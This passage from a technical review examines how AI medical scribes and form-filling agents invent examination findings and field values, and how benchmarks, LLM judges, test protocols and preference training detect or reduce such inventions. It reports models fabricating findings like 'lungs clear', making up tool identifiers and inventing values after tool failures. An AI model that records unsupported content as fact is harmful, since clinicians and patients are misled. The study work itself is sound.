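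Some of the errors would be hard to notice. In one meeting, the participants set a product's target age at 15 to 35, and a model entered 25 to 35. Other errors are only differences in wording, because the benchmark requires an exact match and rejects "First of December" when the answer key has "December 1st". The gap between valid and correct outputs therefore overstates how often the models got facts wrong. Interfaze-Beta, which finished sixth overall, appears to come from the authors' own company.

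The benchmark gives no separate figure for empty fields. Value accuracy is the number of exact matches divided by the number of fields in the answer key. An invented value therefore counts as an error if the key lists the blank field as null, but doesn't affect value accuracy if the key leaves the field out.

A second calculation penalises fields that are not in the key. Suppose the key for the sore-throat visit lists only the throat and temperature, and a note has all five fields. Two of the five match the key, so precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57. For written text, the benchmark sets value accuracy to zero when this F1 is below 0.95. For conversations, it multiplies value accuracy by (0.57/0.90)², or about 0.40.

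But this penalty depends on which fields are present, whatever they contain. The faithful note has the same five fields as the fully filled note, so it would lose just as much, even though three of its fields are marked "not documented in the recording". If a form needs explicit blanks, the answer key has to include them.

### A benchmark with a rate for empty fields

*From Handwriting to Structured Data* tested how well models copy handwritten forms, including medical details, into structured data. It reports accuracy on empty fields separately. Most models recognised at least 85% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 93%. At its 7% error rate, a form with 20 empty fields would end up with 1.4 invented values on average.

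These figures don't transfer directly to AI scribes. On a paper form, a blank field is visible as an empty space next to its label, but when nobody mentions the lungs, nothing in the transcript marks the omission, and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. The benchmark still shows that it is practical to score blanks separately, and that models get some blanks wrong even when they are visible.

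### Agents that fill web forms and call tools

AI agents face the same problem when they complete tasks for a user. *GapLeak* (2026) describes web forms that ask for something the user has not provided. A person can often recognise an unnecessary question and skip it, or give up on the form, but an agent may not. The agent may also be able to find the missing detail in a more sensitive source that the user didn't authorise it to use for the task, so even a true value may not belong in the form. An AI scribe with access to earlier notes could make a similar mistake by copying last year's lung examination into the note for today's visit.

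An agent can ask the user for missing information, unlike a model that makes one pass through a document. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent filling in an employee feedback form. The user had supplied ratings but no answer to a required question about what the employee could do better. The agent entered the ratings, asked the user for the missing comment, and submitted the form with the user's exact words. A scribe usually writes its draft after the patient has left, but an explicit "not documented" shows the clinician what is missing, much as a question would.

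*Template-as-Ontology* (2026) measures how often models make up identifiers in tool calls, in which a model fills in the parameters of a request to another program. In simulated manufacturing systems, models did so in 31 of 72 cases (43%) when they could enter any text, and in none of 72 when the software limited them to a fixed list.

The paper notes that the zero was guaranteed because the software blocked every identifier not on the list. A model can still pick a real supplier code that nobody gave it, just as models in PhantomFill picked a permitted sentiment without evidence.

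*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) comes closer to the medical problem. Its 1,024 test items ask for exact values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin (a blood measurement), that the model can get only by calling a tool, and the tool fails to return a usable value. In six of the eight types of failure tested, the response contains no sign that anything went wrong, much as a transcript contains no sign that an examination is missing. Because every item involves a failure, a model that always declined would never invent a value. Detecting needless blanks would require matching items in which the tool works.

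### Why answers in prose don't settle the question

Researchers have studied abstention more widely in ordinary question answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively. These questions may have no known answer, leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, or depend on opinion or outdated information. The benchmark measures whether a model abstains on them.

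Across 20 models, larger ones were little better at abstaining. Additional reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current products, but they are a reason not to assume that better reasoning leads to more blanks. A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models can internally represent that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. If the same is true of forms, models would invent some entries despite having the information they need to leave them blank.

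A model answering in prose can abstain by giving a tentative answer, explaining what is missing, or asking for more detail, but a form may not allow these responses. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software tools for AI agents that plan changes to genomes, and includes a test of how often models fabricate values. The test scores "a qualified estimate" separately from an abstention and an unsupported assertion, but a fixed list of options has no room for such an estimate. A form also requires a separate decision for each field, and a model that can decline a whole question may be worse at filling two fields and leaving the other three blank.

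In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 invented far less than Claude Haiku 4.5 when answering in prose, but more when filling in a form with required fields. Prose answers can therefore mislead a developer choosing a model to fill in forms.

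## How to tell what a note omitted from what it invented

A free-text note has no fixed list of fields to check, and an LLM judge that simply reads it for mistakes finds inventions far more easily than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges flawed notes and correct notes that were otherwise identical. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

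Inventions and omissions need separate searches, because an invented "lungs clear" appears only in the note and an omitted allergy appears only in the source. A grader finds inventions by checking each statement in the note against the source, and finds omissions by looking in the note for each fact from the source.

### Claim precision and claim recall

Both searches work best on *claims*, single checkable statements taken from a document. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, but "Heart regular, lungs clear, neck supple" is one sentence with three claims, and any of them could be invented. If *C* is the list of claims in the note and *F* is the list of facts that the source establishes, then

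claim precision = (claims in *C* that the source supports) / (all claims in *C*)

claim recall = (facts in *F* that the note contains) / (all facts in *F*).

The share of a note's claims that are invented is 1 minus the precision, and the share of the source's facts that the note omits is 1 minus the recall. In the sore-throat visit, the source contains two facts about the examination, the red tonsils and the temperature. The three draft notes score as follows.

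| Note | Supported claims | Claim precision | Facts recorded | Claim recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Fully filled | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 of 0 | Undefined | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The table's count of claims excludes the faithful note's three "not documented in the recording" entries, because counting them would let a model raise its precision by adding blanks. For example, a note with two supported findings and one invention has a precision of 0.67. Adding seven true "not documented" entries would raise that to 0.9 without removing the invention.

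#### Which document to compare with

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, defined claim precision and claim recall for medical text, but they compared the model's note with a note written by a person. GPT-4 splits both notes into claims, and an evaluator model decides whether each claim follows from the other note. If *y* is the human note, *y*′ is the model's note, and *L* is the list of claims in a note, their formulas are

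claim recall = (1/|*L*(*y*)|) × Σ I[*y*′ ⇒ *l*], summed over each claim *l* in *L*(*y*)

claim precision = (1/|*L*(*y*′)|) × Σ I[*y* ⇒ *l*], summed over each claim *l* in *L*(*y*′)

where I is 1 if the claim follows from the note and 0 if it doesn't.

This is a problem for findings from examinations that weren't done, because clinicians' own notes contain statements that the recording doesn't support. Suppose the clinician in the sore-throat visit filled in all five fields as usual, with a normal neck, heart and lungs. Compared with that note, the fully filled draft scores 1 on both measures, while the faithful draft's recall drops to 0.4. The choice of comparison matters even more if a developer uses DocLens scores as a training reward.

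DocLens has one check against the source, called *citation recall*. The model cites the lines of conversation behind each statement, and the evaluator decides whether those lines together support it. An invented "lungs clear" should fail, because no line supports it. But DocLens doesn't search the conversation for facts that the note left out. Xie and colleagues found that the DocLens metrics agreed with medical experts substantially better than common metrics, many of which measure overlap in wording.

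Schumacher and colleagues built MED-OMIT in 2023 to measure omissions in medical summaries. Fox and colleagues, who call it the direct ancestor of their own method, say it lists facts and weights them by importance, so a missing allergy can count more than a missing minor detail.

*Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) checks for both omissions and inventions. A model writes questions from the source and from the note, all with "yes" as the correct answer, and then answers each set using only the other document. If it can't answer a question about the source from the note, the note has probably left something out. If it can't answer a question about the note, such as "Were the lungs clear?", from the source, the note has probably invented the finding. On clinical notes, gpt-oss-20b scored highest for covering the source (97.33 out of 100), while qwen3-4b did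 better at adding nothing to it (95.83). A single combined score would hide that difference. The method uses only about ten questions per document, so it could easily miss one invented finding in a long note.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) also scored factual support and completeness separately, on 250 synthetic visits. The reference notes supplied with the visits scored 0.989 for support but 82.5% for completeness, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.992 and 98.5%. The reference notes rarely contained unsupported statements but left a lot out, so they would be a poor standard for judging omissions.

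### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Checking every claim and fact is slow, so developers often give a judge the transcript and the note and ask whether anything is wrong. To test this, Fox and colleagues needed correct notes and versions with a known error. Clinicians' reference notes disagreed with their transcripts, so the researchers had to repair them first. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, other models audited the list, and the researchers used it to correct the reference note. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the audited lists included 646 of the 650 facts the researchers had listed.

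They then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The main results use 112 clean notes and 495 of the pairs, including 293 omissions.

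Each of the eight judge designs checked either support alone or both support and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times. The two "paired score" columns below give the probability that the judge rates the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half. The last two columns give the share of notes the judge flags when it sees only one version.

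| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
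| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter more in practice, because a clinic has no clean version to compare with. None of the eight designs is usable, because those that caught about 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes, and the others caught fewer than 10% of the omissions.

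All eight designs used a GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. When Fox and colleagues ran two of them on a Gemini model, the gap remained, with scores of 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions and 0.951 and 0.961 for other errors. One of the two flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the clean ones, so a different model can help. The Gemini model couldn't run with reasoning fully off, which may account for part of the improvement.

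The high scores for added content don't show that judges are good at spotting findings from examinations that weren't done. The 202 additions and alterations cover many kinds of error, and the study doesn't score invented examinations separately.

#### The same problem outside medicine

Language models are worse at finding omissions than insertions in ordinary documents too. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, models received an original document and an edited one side by side. According to Fox and colleagues, the models found insertions with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of document, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for omissions.

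Fu and colleagues trace this to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to other pieces. Attention can match inserted text, but it has nothing to match where text is missing. When the researchers put placeholder markers in the gaps, the models recovered much of their lost performance.

A judge can't add markers where a clinical note has gaps without first finding the gaps. But an explicit "not documented in the recording" works much like a marker. If the clinician did say that the lungs were clear, that entry is false, and the judge can check it against the transcript. Needless blanks should therefore be easier to detect when the scribe writes them out than when it omits the line, though nobody in this research has tested that.

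#### Rewording the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to look for omissions. Fox and colleagues had a judge in commercial use with instructions not to count omissions as errors. They tried three versions of its prompt on the same notes.

| Prompt | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
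| Line about omissions deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions added | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

The added instruction helped, but the judge still missed three quarters of the omissions and flagged one clean note in eight. In the eight designs, asking for completeness mostly made the judge stricter with every note. Prompt optimisation software repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored better, but this raised the score by only 0.004 on notes that weren't used in the optimisation.

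Fox and colleagues argue that asking a judge "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. The judge can compare an invented dose with the transcript, but it will notice a missing dose only if it looks for one. Their best evidence is that detection improved when they gave the judge a list of specific facts to look for.

### Checking fact by fact

Two methods worked better. The first, the *pipeline*, splits the task into several model calls. One call lists about 39 important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another drops weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A third checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

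The other method uses a single prompt written by the optimisation software. The judge lists the facts in the transcript and then checks each one. This didn't work with reasoning turned off, but with reasoning turned on it was the better detector. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
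| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Omissions flagged when the fact survives elsewhere in the note | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods still miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more of them for about a tenth of the price, but it returns a score, such as 9, so a clinician has to reread the whole note to find what is missing. The other method names the omission, such as "penicillin allergy missing", which a clinician can check in seconds.

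Fox and colleagues also tested which part of the method helped. On a smaller set of held-out pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786, so this step accounted for most of the improvement. Extra reasoning without the list raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.670.

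The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, which may have given it an unfair advantage. This is less likely because a cruder fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, reached 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician also reviewed ten sampled notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician didn't know which system had made which judgment, but was one of the paper's authors.

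Averaging the verdicts loses most of the benefit. One missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average, so clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging notes by their average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Claim recall has the same weakness, since a note that omits only a severe allergy can still have a recall of 0.97.

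The pipeline is also poor at finding inventions, because an invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the note. Its paired score for added or altered content was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. A clinic that used the pipeline would need a separate check for inventions.

#### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section might omit a tender abdomen that the assessment still mentions. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four (7.0%), which is about how often it flags a clean note.

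In 55 of the 61 cases that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looked only at the examination section would not see the finding, even though the note as a whole arguably isn't missing anything. They suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. Separate checks would suit examination findings well, because other doctors expect to find them in the Objective section.

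#### Results on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict census did not count. Even so, a clinic can't rely on a threshold set on artificial notes. With a new threshold chosen for the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 notes with an omission, and in 34 of them it appeared to name the same missing fact as the census, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

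### When an inference counts as an invention

Researchers disagree about what counts as "supported" rather than invented. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a note always involves interpretation, and that judges wrongly penalise it. They had an LLM judge check notes from 100 consultations twice. It flagged 35.2% of the content when it accepted only what the transcript stated directly, and 9.1% when it also accepted paraphrases and clinically reasonable inferences and could consult medical reference data. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

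Many of Vachhani and colleagues' examples are convincing. The strict judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial pain" because the patient had said it hurt after eating. It also rejected a diagnosis of acid reflux that the doctor hadn't named but that the patient's symptoms suggested. The researchers warn that if developers penalise models for such entries, the models may stop making useful inferences.

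But the brand name and the paraphrase aren't inferences, and any sensible check against the source would accept them. The published claim-by-claim comparison covers only one consultation, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from accepting inferences. The second judge also had both new instructions and new reference data. And although 9.1% is close to the human figure, the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims.

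One of the inferences the judge accepts is an examination finding, the note's description of the patient as "alert, in no acute distress". The judge accepts it as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs. But the transcript that Vachhani and colleagues print contains no vital signs, so the judge used one unsupported finding to justify another.

#### "No respiratory distress" and "lungs clear"

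A useful test is whether the recording would probably be different if the statement were false. If the patient with reflux had described different symptoms, the transcript would contain those instead, so the transcript is evidence for the diagnosis.

An audio recording can partly support "no respiratory distress". A patient who is struggling to breathe may gasp or speak in short bursts, and a recording might pick that up. A judge that reads only the transcript has much less evidence, because the text omits the sound of breathing. Clinicians also assess distress by looking at the patient, for example at how hard the chest is working, so a scribe with access to the audio would do better to write "speaking in full sentences", which the recording supports.

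If nobody mentions the lungs during a visit, the recording isn't enough to support the entry "lungs clear." A phone on the desk doesn't pick up what the clinician hears through a stethoscope. A clinician who heard something abnormal would probably have mentioned it, so silence is slight evidence that the lungs were normal. But the entry also implies that somebody listened to them, and the recording would be the same if nobody had.

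Under the rules that Vachhani and colleagues gave their judge, it could either accept or reject "lungs clear" when listening to the chest was never mentioned. The judge must reject any "procedure or test not mentioned", which would seem to include listening to the chest. But it must also accept standard summary statements that fit the overall picture, and "lungs clear" is a standard phrase in medicine.

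Fatehi and colleagues make a similar exception. Their system's check for accepting a note doesn't count unsupported "pertinent negatives" as errors. These are relevant signs or symptoms that the clinician checked for and did not find. If the system classifies an invented "no wheeze" as a pertinent negative, the note can pass even though it records an examination that was not done.

The table shows how a grader could apply the test.

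| Statement in the note | Evidence in the source | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes lisinopril | The patient says Zestril | Supported |
| No wheezes | The doctor says the lungs are clear | Supported, as a standard expansion |
| Probable acid reflux, under Assessment | Burning pain that rises into the chest | Inference |
| No respiratory distress | Perhaps the sound of the patient's speech | Inference from audio, invention from a transcript |
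| Lungs clear | None | Invention |

The second row comes from the prompt of the commercial judge that Fox and colleagues tested. It allows the longer phrase if the doctor said the finding aloud.

In a SOAP note, a grader can accept reasonable inferences under Assessment, but under Objective should ask for evidence that somebody made the observation. This rule keeps most of what Vachhani and colleagues want to protect, since the diagnoses and treatment plans in their examples aren't in the Objective section.

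### How far clinicians agree

Human labels alone don't settle these questions. In the study by Bergman and colleagues, the clinicians' agreement on flagged errors was only 0.24, and Fox and colleagues report that the automated judge's verdicts fell within the range of the clinicians' disagreement. In another study from Bergman's group, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a vendor's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

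Clinicians also overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. In another, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of other errors. People therefore don't seem to share the judges' particular weakness with omissions, but clinicians miss too many errors for their reviews to be a reliable reference standard.

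Written criteria may make severity grades more consistent. Two models that graded the same details without a rubric had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.177. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.662, but they were a different pair and graded more items. A physician author graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 of those grades and differing by one grade on the other six. An independent clinician matched 9 of 12 grades on findings from the census.

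The top grade, "critical", was less stable. Of ten missing facts that the pipeline had graded critical, the physician agreed on only one when grading blind and on six after seeing more context. All ten mattered clinically, so the disagreement was about how serious they were.

### A protocol for testing a scribe

In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) asks evaluators who compare AI summaries with clinicians' summaries to report correctness, completeness and safety separately from preference. A test for findings from examinations that were not done can build on that in six steps.

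1. **Choose visits where the evaluator knows what happened in the room.** Scripted visits with actors are the easiest. They should include examinations with spoken findings, silent examinations, examinations that the clinician says aloud they are skipping, and body parts that nobody examines or mentions.
2. **Include visits with no physical examination.** Telephone calls work well, as in the census. Each call needs a matching visit in which the clinician examines the patient and speaks the findings. Without these, a scribe that always deleted the examination section would get a perfect score.
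3. **List the facts in each source before reading the notes.** The list should include statements such as "the clinician could not examine the patient". Fox and colleagues include the explicit absence of an examination in their own fact lists. Graders should assign each fact a severity at this stage, before they know which ones the scribe missed.
4. **Check every claim in the note against the source.** Graders label it supported, inference or invention, and mark whether it is an examination finding.
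5. **Look for every listed fact in the note, section by section.** Graders label it present, in the wrong section, or omitted. If the note has an explicit blank where the fact should be, they also record a needless blank.
6. **Have two clinicians label a sample independently.** The evaluator publishes their agreement along with the exact instructions, since the instructions alone can change the error rate several times over.

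The results need separate denominators.

| Measure | Count | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventions | Claims that the source doesn't support | All claims in the notes, without explicit blanks |
| Unperformed findings | Notes that report a physical examination | Notes from visits known to contain no examination |
| Omissions | Facts missing from the notes | All facts in the sources |
| Needless blanks | Fields left blank although the source gives a value | All fields for which the source gives a value |

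Needless blanks are also omissions, so adding the two totals would count those blanks twice. The evaluator can report inferences separately, which lets readers calculate the invention rate with inferences counted either as errors or as supported. The result then doesn't depend on which side of that dispute the evaluator takes.

Severity weights keep an average from hiding a serious error. Suppose a visit has 38 facts, of which eight are critical and count five points each, and 30 are minor and count one each, for a total of 70 points. A note that omits one critical fact loses 5 of 70 points (7.1%), while a note that omits two minor facts loses 2 (2.9%). Without weights, the note with the critical omission would look better, with a recall of 0.97 against 0.95. The weights are a matter of judgement, and clinicians disagree about what is critical, so the evaluator should also publish the unweighted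 count for each grade. Inventions can be weighted the same way, by assigning points to the invented claims.

A test needs many visits without an examination to show that a scribe rarely invents one. If a scribe invents no examinations in 30 such visits, its true rate could still be almost 10%, because a scribe that invented one in 9.5% of visits would get through 30 without inventing any about one time in 20. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 visits with no invented examinations.

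## Training on corrected notes and paired examples

A model that learned to write "lungs clear" from clinicians' notes can learn from corrected notes to leave the field blank when no one examined the lungs. The simplest method is to remove every unsupported statement from the training notes and fine-tune the model on the result. Another is to show the model two versions of the same note and train it to prefer the one without the unsupported statement. Both methods have reduced unsupported statements in studies of hospital summaries and X-ray reports, but none of those studies counted findings from examinations that were not done.

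### Cleaning the training notes

To clean a training note, someone compares it with its source and deletes or rewrites whatever the source doesn't support. If the clinician's note of the sore-throat visit reports a normal neck, heart and lungs but the recording doesn't support those findings, the cleaned version has "not documented in the recording" in those three fields, because deleting the lines would teach the model to leave ambiguous gaps.

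Cleaning doesn't have to be perfect to help. In the earlier example of 100 training visits that never mention the lungs, 70 notes said "lungs clear". If the cleaner removes the phrase from 60% of those, 28 still contain it, and the model that best imitates the notes gives the phrase a probability of 0.28. The scribe would always leave the field blank with greedy decoding, but random sampling would still produce the invented finding in 28% of notes for such visits.

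Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether cleaning the training data works. Two sixth-year medical students compared 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital with the section of each patient's record that describes the hospital stay. They found 286 unsupported or wrong statements, though many were probably true, because the doctors knew things that weren't in that section. The researchers then removed or replaced these statements by hand.

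The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, with either five original summaries or five cleaned ones. Each version summarized the same 20 hospital stays, and the students counted the errors without knowing which version had written each summary.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
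| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Training on cleaned summaries cut Llama's hallucinations by 40%. Completeness barely changed, with Llama's summaries missing nearly four key facts on average either way. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medication details fell from nine to one and unsupported conditions from 16 to seven. The two copies of Llama differed only in their training summaries, so this is good evidence that models learn to make unsupported statements from summaries written by clinicians. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, which suggests that a strong model may gain little from cleaned examples beyond avoiding the harm done by bad ones.

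The test was small, and the labels were uncertain. The two students, working separately, agreed on only about half of the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries. Labelling those 100 summaries took each of them 30 hours, plus six hours to settle disagreements, so a vendor with a million notes would have to automate the work.

#### Signed notes as training data

Scribe vendors can get corrections more cheaply from the edits clinicians make before signing drafts, but some of those edits add findings that the transcript doesn't support. For example, a clinician who felt the neck without mentioning it aloud will add "no swollen glands" during review. The addition is true and improves the note, but a model trained to produce the signed note from the same transcript learns to write neck findings without evidence.

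In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians had edited contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. The study looked at the Assessment and Plan sections, so this figure doesn't include examination findings. Several of the researchers work at Abridge, a scribe vendor.

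Real edits aren't public, so the researchers simulated them for a training experiment. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what the clinician had written. GPT-5.5 then classified each edit by whether the earlier notes supported it. The researchers trained each model once on all the edits and once with the unsupported edits undone.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the record. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94, Llama 3.1 8B from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma 3 4B from 2.32 to 2.14. With the unsupported edits undone, the models kept much of the gain in resemblance and lost little or no accuracy. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 to 220 words, so it didn't stay accurate by saying less.

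Nurse practitioners who compared summaries of ten hospital stays reached a similar conclusion. For eight of the stays, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the untrained model for nine.

The main weakness is that GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and filtered them. The findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, but real clinicians may edit differently.

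### Direct preference optimization

Fine-tuning on a cleaned note shows the model what to write, but not the invented text it should avoid. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, each training example has a source, a preferred output *w* and a rejected output *l*. Unlike the preference training described earlier, DPO needs no separate reward model.

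The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. Let π(*w*) be the probability that the model in training gives the preferred output, and π₀(*w*) the probability that the frozen copy gives it. For one example, the loss is

L = −ln σ(β*d*), where *d* = ln[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − ln[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)].

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity *d* measures how much more likely the preferred output has become, relative to the rejected one, since training began. The loss falls as *d* rises. A smaller value of the constant β lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

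Suppose the frozen copy gives "lungs clear" a probability of 0.7 and the blank 0.3, and the example marks the blank as preferred. At the start, *d* is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, *d* is 3.04, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.55. Training to imitate the 100 notes stopped at 0.7 for "lungs clear", because that matched how often clinicians wrote the phrase. The DPO loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the blank becomes more likely.

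#### Earlier scans that the model never saw

The closest parallel to recording an examination that was not done comes from radiology. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports include phrases like "cardiac size is unchanged". A model trained on these reports, but given only the new image, learns to write comparisons with scans it was not given. As with a silent examination, the clinician wrote from evidence that the model lacked.

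In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to stop models from inventing prior exams. They had GPT-4 check 19,806 reports line by line. It rewrote lines that contained both a comparison with a prior exam and current information, so "consolidation has worsened" became "consolidation is present", and marked for deletion any line that contained only a comparison. They then used the edited report as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one.

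Most lines in the two versions are identical, and standard DPO gives them all the same weight. The researchers therefore also tried a weight γ for lines unrelated to earlier scans. With γ = 1 the loss is standard DPO, with γ = 0.5 the unrelated lines count half as much, and with γ = 0 they don't count. For the first two result columns below, the researchers used a list of keywords to find comparisons in 1,383 test cases. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident read 33 cases.

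| Model | Lines citing an earlier scan, per report | Reports citing one | Reports with a major error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by 69% to 79%. The version that removed the most also had the most major errors, although a difference of seven reports out of 33 could be partly due to chance. Standard DPO removed more than two thirds of the invented comparisons without changing the major error rate, so it looks like the safer choice.

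Fine-tuning on the edited reports barely changed the number of comparisons, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone isn't enough. But the model may have been imitating comparisons that remained in the edited reports. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, leaving 23,169 lines with comparisons in 19,806 reports, or 1.17 per report. A model that imitated those reports perfectly would write about 1.17 such lines per report, close to the measured 1.28. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on properly cleaned reports would fail.

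It does show that poor cleaning affects DPO less. The rejected reports averaged 2.95 comparisons and the preferred ones 1.17, and DPO trains on the differences between the two versions. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both, so it contributes little to training.

### Letting a detector build the pairs

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, automated the production of pairs. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) had already used synthetic edits to build preference pairs for clinical summaries, but with error types fixed in advance. The newer method, published in May, starts from errors in the model's own drafts:

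1. The model summarises a hospital stay for the patient.
2. A hallucination detector marks statements that the source doesn't seem to support.
3. The model revises the draft. It corrects or removes the marked statements, keeps any that turn out to be accurate, and adds important facts that are missing.
4. The detector checks the revision, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a limit.
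5. The revised summary becomes the preferred output, the first draft becomes the rejected one, and the developer trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat matches medical terms in the summary against terms in the source, and a prompted language model follows written guidelines for finding errors. They tested on the collection that Hegselmann and colleagues had built from 20 hospital stays. Clinicians counted the hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries and scored each summary's quality from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it.

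| Method | Hallucinations | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
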